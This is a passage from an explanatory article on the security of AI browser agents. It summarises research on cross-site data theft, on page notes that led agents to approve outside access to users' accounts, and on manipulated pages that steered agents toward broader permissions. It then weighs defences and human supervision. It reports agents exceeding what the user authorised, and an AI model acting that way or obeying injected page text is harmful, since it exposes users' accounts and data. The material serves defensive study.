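Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to limit the damage a bad website can do. The policy stops one site from reading or changing another site's content, so a shopping site can't read a bank account open in the next tab. An agent that can read and type on both sites could still carry information from one to the other.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026. ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet all read content that a page had embedded from other sites. The advertisement on the kettle page could be such content. In Atlas, the researchers showed that a page could steal data from an embedded frame, and that an embedded frame could steal data from the page around it.

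In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's basic test of whether an agent obeys a page, the user asked the agent to do what the page instructed, so the test doesn't show that Atlas would obey the page unasked. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection. The other three agents refused the same instructions, but the researchers attribute this to the models' guardrails. A more sophisticated attack might get past those guardrails, and the browsers would then allow the theft.

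Information can also cross between sites without any injected instruction. When the researchers later asked Comet about test pages on different sites, it combined facts from them because its memory included earlier chats. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a similar record within a task, containing the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses. A false customer-service number from a fake kettle shop could resurface this way when the user needs to return a kettle to the real shop.

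Several browsers and extensions limit what their AI tools can read or do. Google restricts Chrome's agent to sites related to the task, though Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related. Anthropic blocks its extension from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Brave, Chrome and Claude for Chrome need the user's permission before the agent can read other tabs, while Microsoft's Edge lets its agent read them freely. Firefox sends its chatbot only the text of the main page, when the user clicks a button to request a summary. According to the University of Washington, where both researchers work, Firefox's AI mode was the least risky of the seven tools studied and also the most limited. It couldn't type into web pages, so it couldn't make purchases.

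### Permission and confirmation

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. To buy the kettle, it might get a browser signed in to the shop but not to the user's email, and a payment card with a $40 limit. A hijacked agent could still waste the $40, but it couldn't spend more or send messages in the user's name. The user has to set up these limits, and they also stop the agent from looking up a delivery address in the user's email.

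Asking for confirmation before a payment or the release of private data protects the user only if the user is the one who answers. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, asked browser agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 to perform tasks such as summarising a page. A note on the page presented an extra authorisation step as part of the work. In all 73 runs with this note, the agents approved another company's access to the user's account or registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. They did neither in the 92 runs with a harmless note. When Haiku was instructed that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 access attacks still succeeded.

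Hossen then moved the check to the service that receives the approval. Before the agent starts, the service gets a list of exactly what the task authorises and rejects everything else. The agents behaved as badly as before, but the service rejected the request in all 70 attack runs. It accepted the action in all 73 runs where the user's task had named it. For the kettle, the shop or bank might receive a list that permits one order, up to $40, to the user's address. This requires the shop or bank to cooperate, and somebody still has to translate the user's request into the list correctly.

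Asking the user about everything isn't a good substitute. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people miss warnings and tire of permission requests. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a May 2026 user study listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, proposes using machine learning to predict people's permission decisions. Users would then face fewer questions, but a wrong prediction could grant access they had never considered.

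### People watching an agent

In the second phase of their study of 16 deceptive designs, Tang and colleagues tested whether people could protect themselves by supervising an agent. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched OpenAI's Operator do the other eight. They didn't know the study was about deceptive designs.

Supervision raised the avoidance rate for ten designs, left it unchanged for four and lowered it for two. Some gains were large:

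| Design | Working alone: avoided (%) | Watching the agent: avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected option | 33.3 | 80.0 |
| Confusing question | 45.5 | 81.8 |
| Extra item or hidden cost | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| Forced disclosure | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Disguised information | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Social proof | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Forced registration | 40.0 | 25.0 |

Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one person's decision moves a rate by about nine percentage points. The fall for social proof may be due to a single person's decision.

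The supervised results also combine the effects of the participants' caution and Operator's own behavior, and Operator had avoided many of the designs by itself in the first phase. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, which counted as avoidance even if they hadn't spotted the design. Ending a task also leaves it unfinished, so a user who avoided the pre-ticked warranty this way would not have bought the kettle.

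Participants noticed fewer manipulations while supervising the agent. They reported noticing nothing in 66 percent of responses, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said they hadn't seen the others. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the moving screen, and they often missed actions.

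The participants watched recordings. They could pause the video, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement, but they couldn't take over and untick a box. Live supervision might work better because users can intervene, but it might also work worse, because the participants had nothing else to do during the hour-long study, and a user who has delegated a purchase will probably be doing something else.

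Participants nearly always examined an action when the agent asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order. But asking doesn't help much if the user misunderstands the choice. In the first phase, Operator stopped to ask about the forced registration, yet three-quarters of the participants supervising it still accepted it, and some participants considered such registration normal for a website.

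### Choosing among permitted kettles

If a badge leads the agent to buy a worse kettle at $38, it still visits the right shop, stays under the price limit and sends the order to the right address. COBRA's limits, site isolation and a spending cap would all allow the purchase. Comparing the pixels with the page's code wouldn't help either, because the badge is really on the page.

The closest test of a remedy is *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which gave three agents tasks that required one permission, such as access to a photo, and offered a minimal option, a broader one and a refusal. When the page highlighted and preselected the broader option, the agents chose the minimal permission in only 12 to 40 percent of the tasks. On a neutral page, two of the agents had chosen it in 72 and 82 percent. The agents still completed 98 to 100 percent of the tasks on the manipulated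 page, so measuring only completion would have missed the problem.

Wang and colleagues had the agent copy the options as text and gave them to a second instance of the same model, together with the user's request but without the screenshot. If the two disagreed, both reconsidered, and the second made the final decision. The agents then chose the minimal permission in 96 to 100 percent of cases and completed as many tasks as before. An instruction to grant only the minimum worked less well, raising one agent's rate from 26 to 68 percent. The second opinion requires additional model calls.

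This should also work for a request for the cheapest 1.7-litre kettle, because the second model can work out the right answer from the text. It is less promising for a request for "a good kettle", because position and badges also swayed Allouah and colleagues' shopping agents when they read plain text. Hiding the screenshot would remove the badge's colour, but the second model would still read its words.

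Planning in advance could help by fixing how to choose as well as what to do. Before the agent opens the shop, the planner could write a rule to buy the cheapest kettle that holds at least 1.7 litres and has a rating above four stars. The badge would then not affect the decision, provided the perception model reads the prices and ratings correctly. If the request is too vague for a rule, the planner could ask the user what matters. COBRA's planner asked for missing details, such as a delivery address, in 20 of 22 underspecified cases, but nobody has tested whether it asks about missing preferences.

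A confirmation prompt would need to show more than "Buy the steel kettle for $34?", which gives the user no reason to object. One of Tang and colleagues' participants wanted the agent to present its top three choices and let the user decide, although a badge could still determine which three kettles make the list. Shuffling the products before the agent reads them would at least stop a seller from profiting by buying the top slot, even if the agent still favoured whichever kettle came first.
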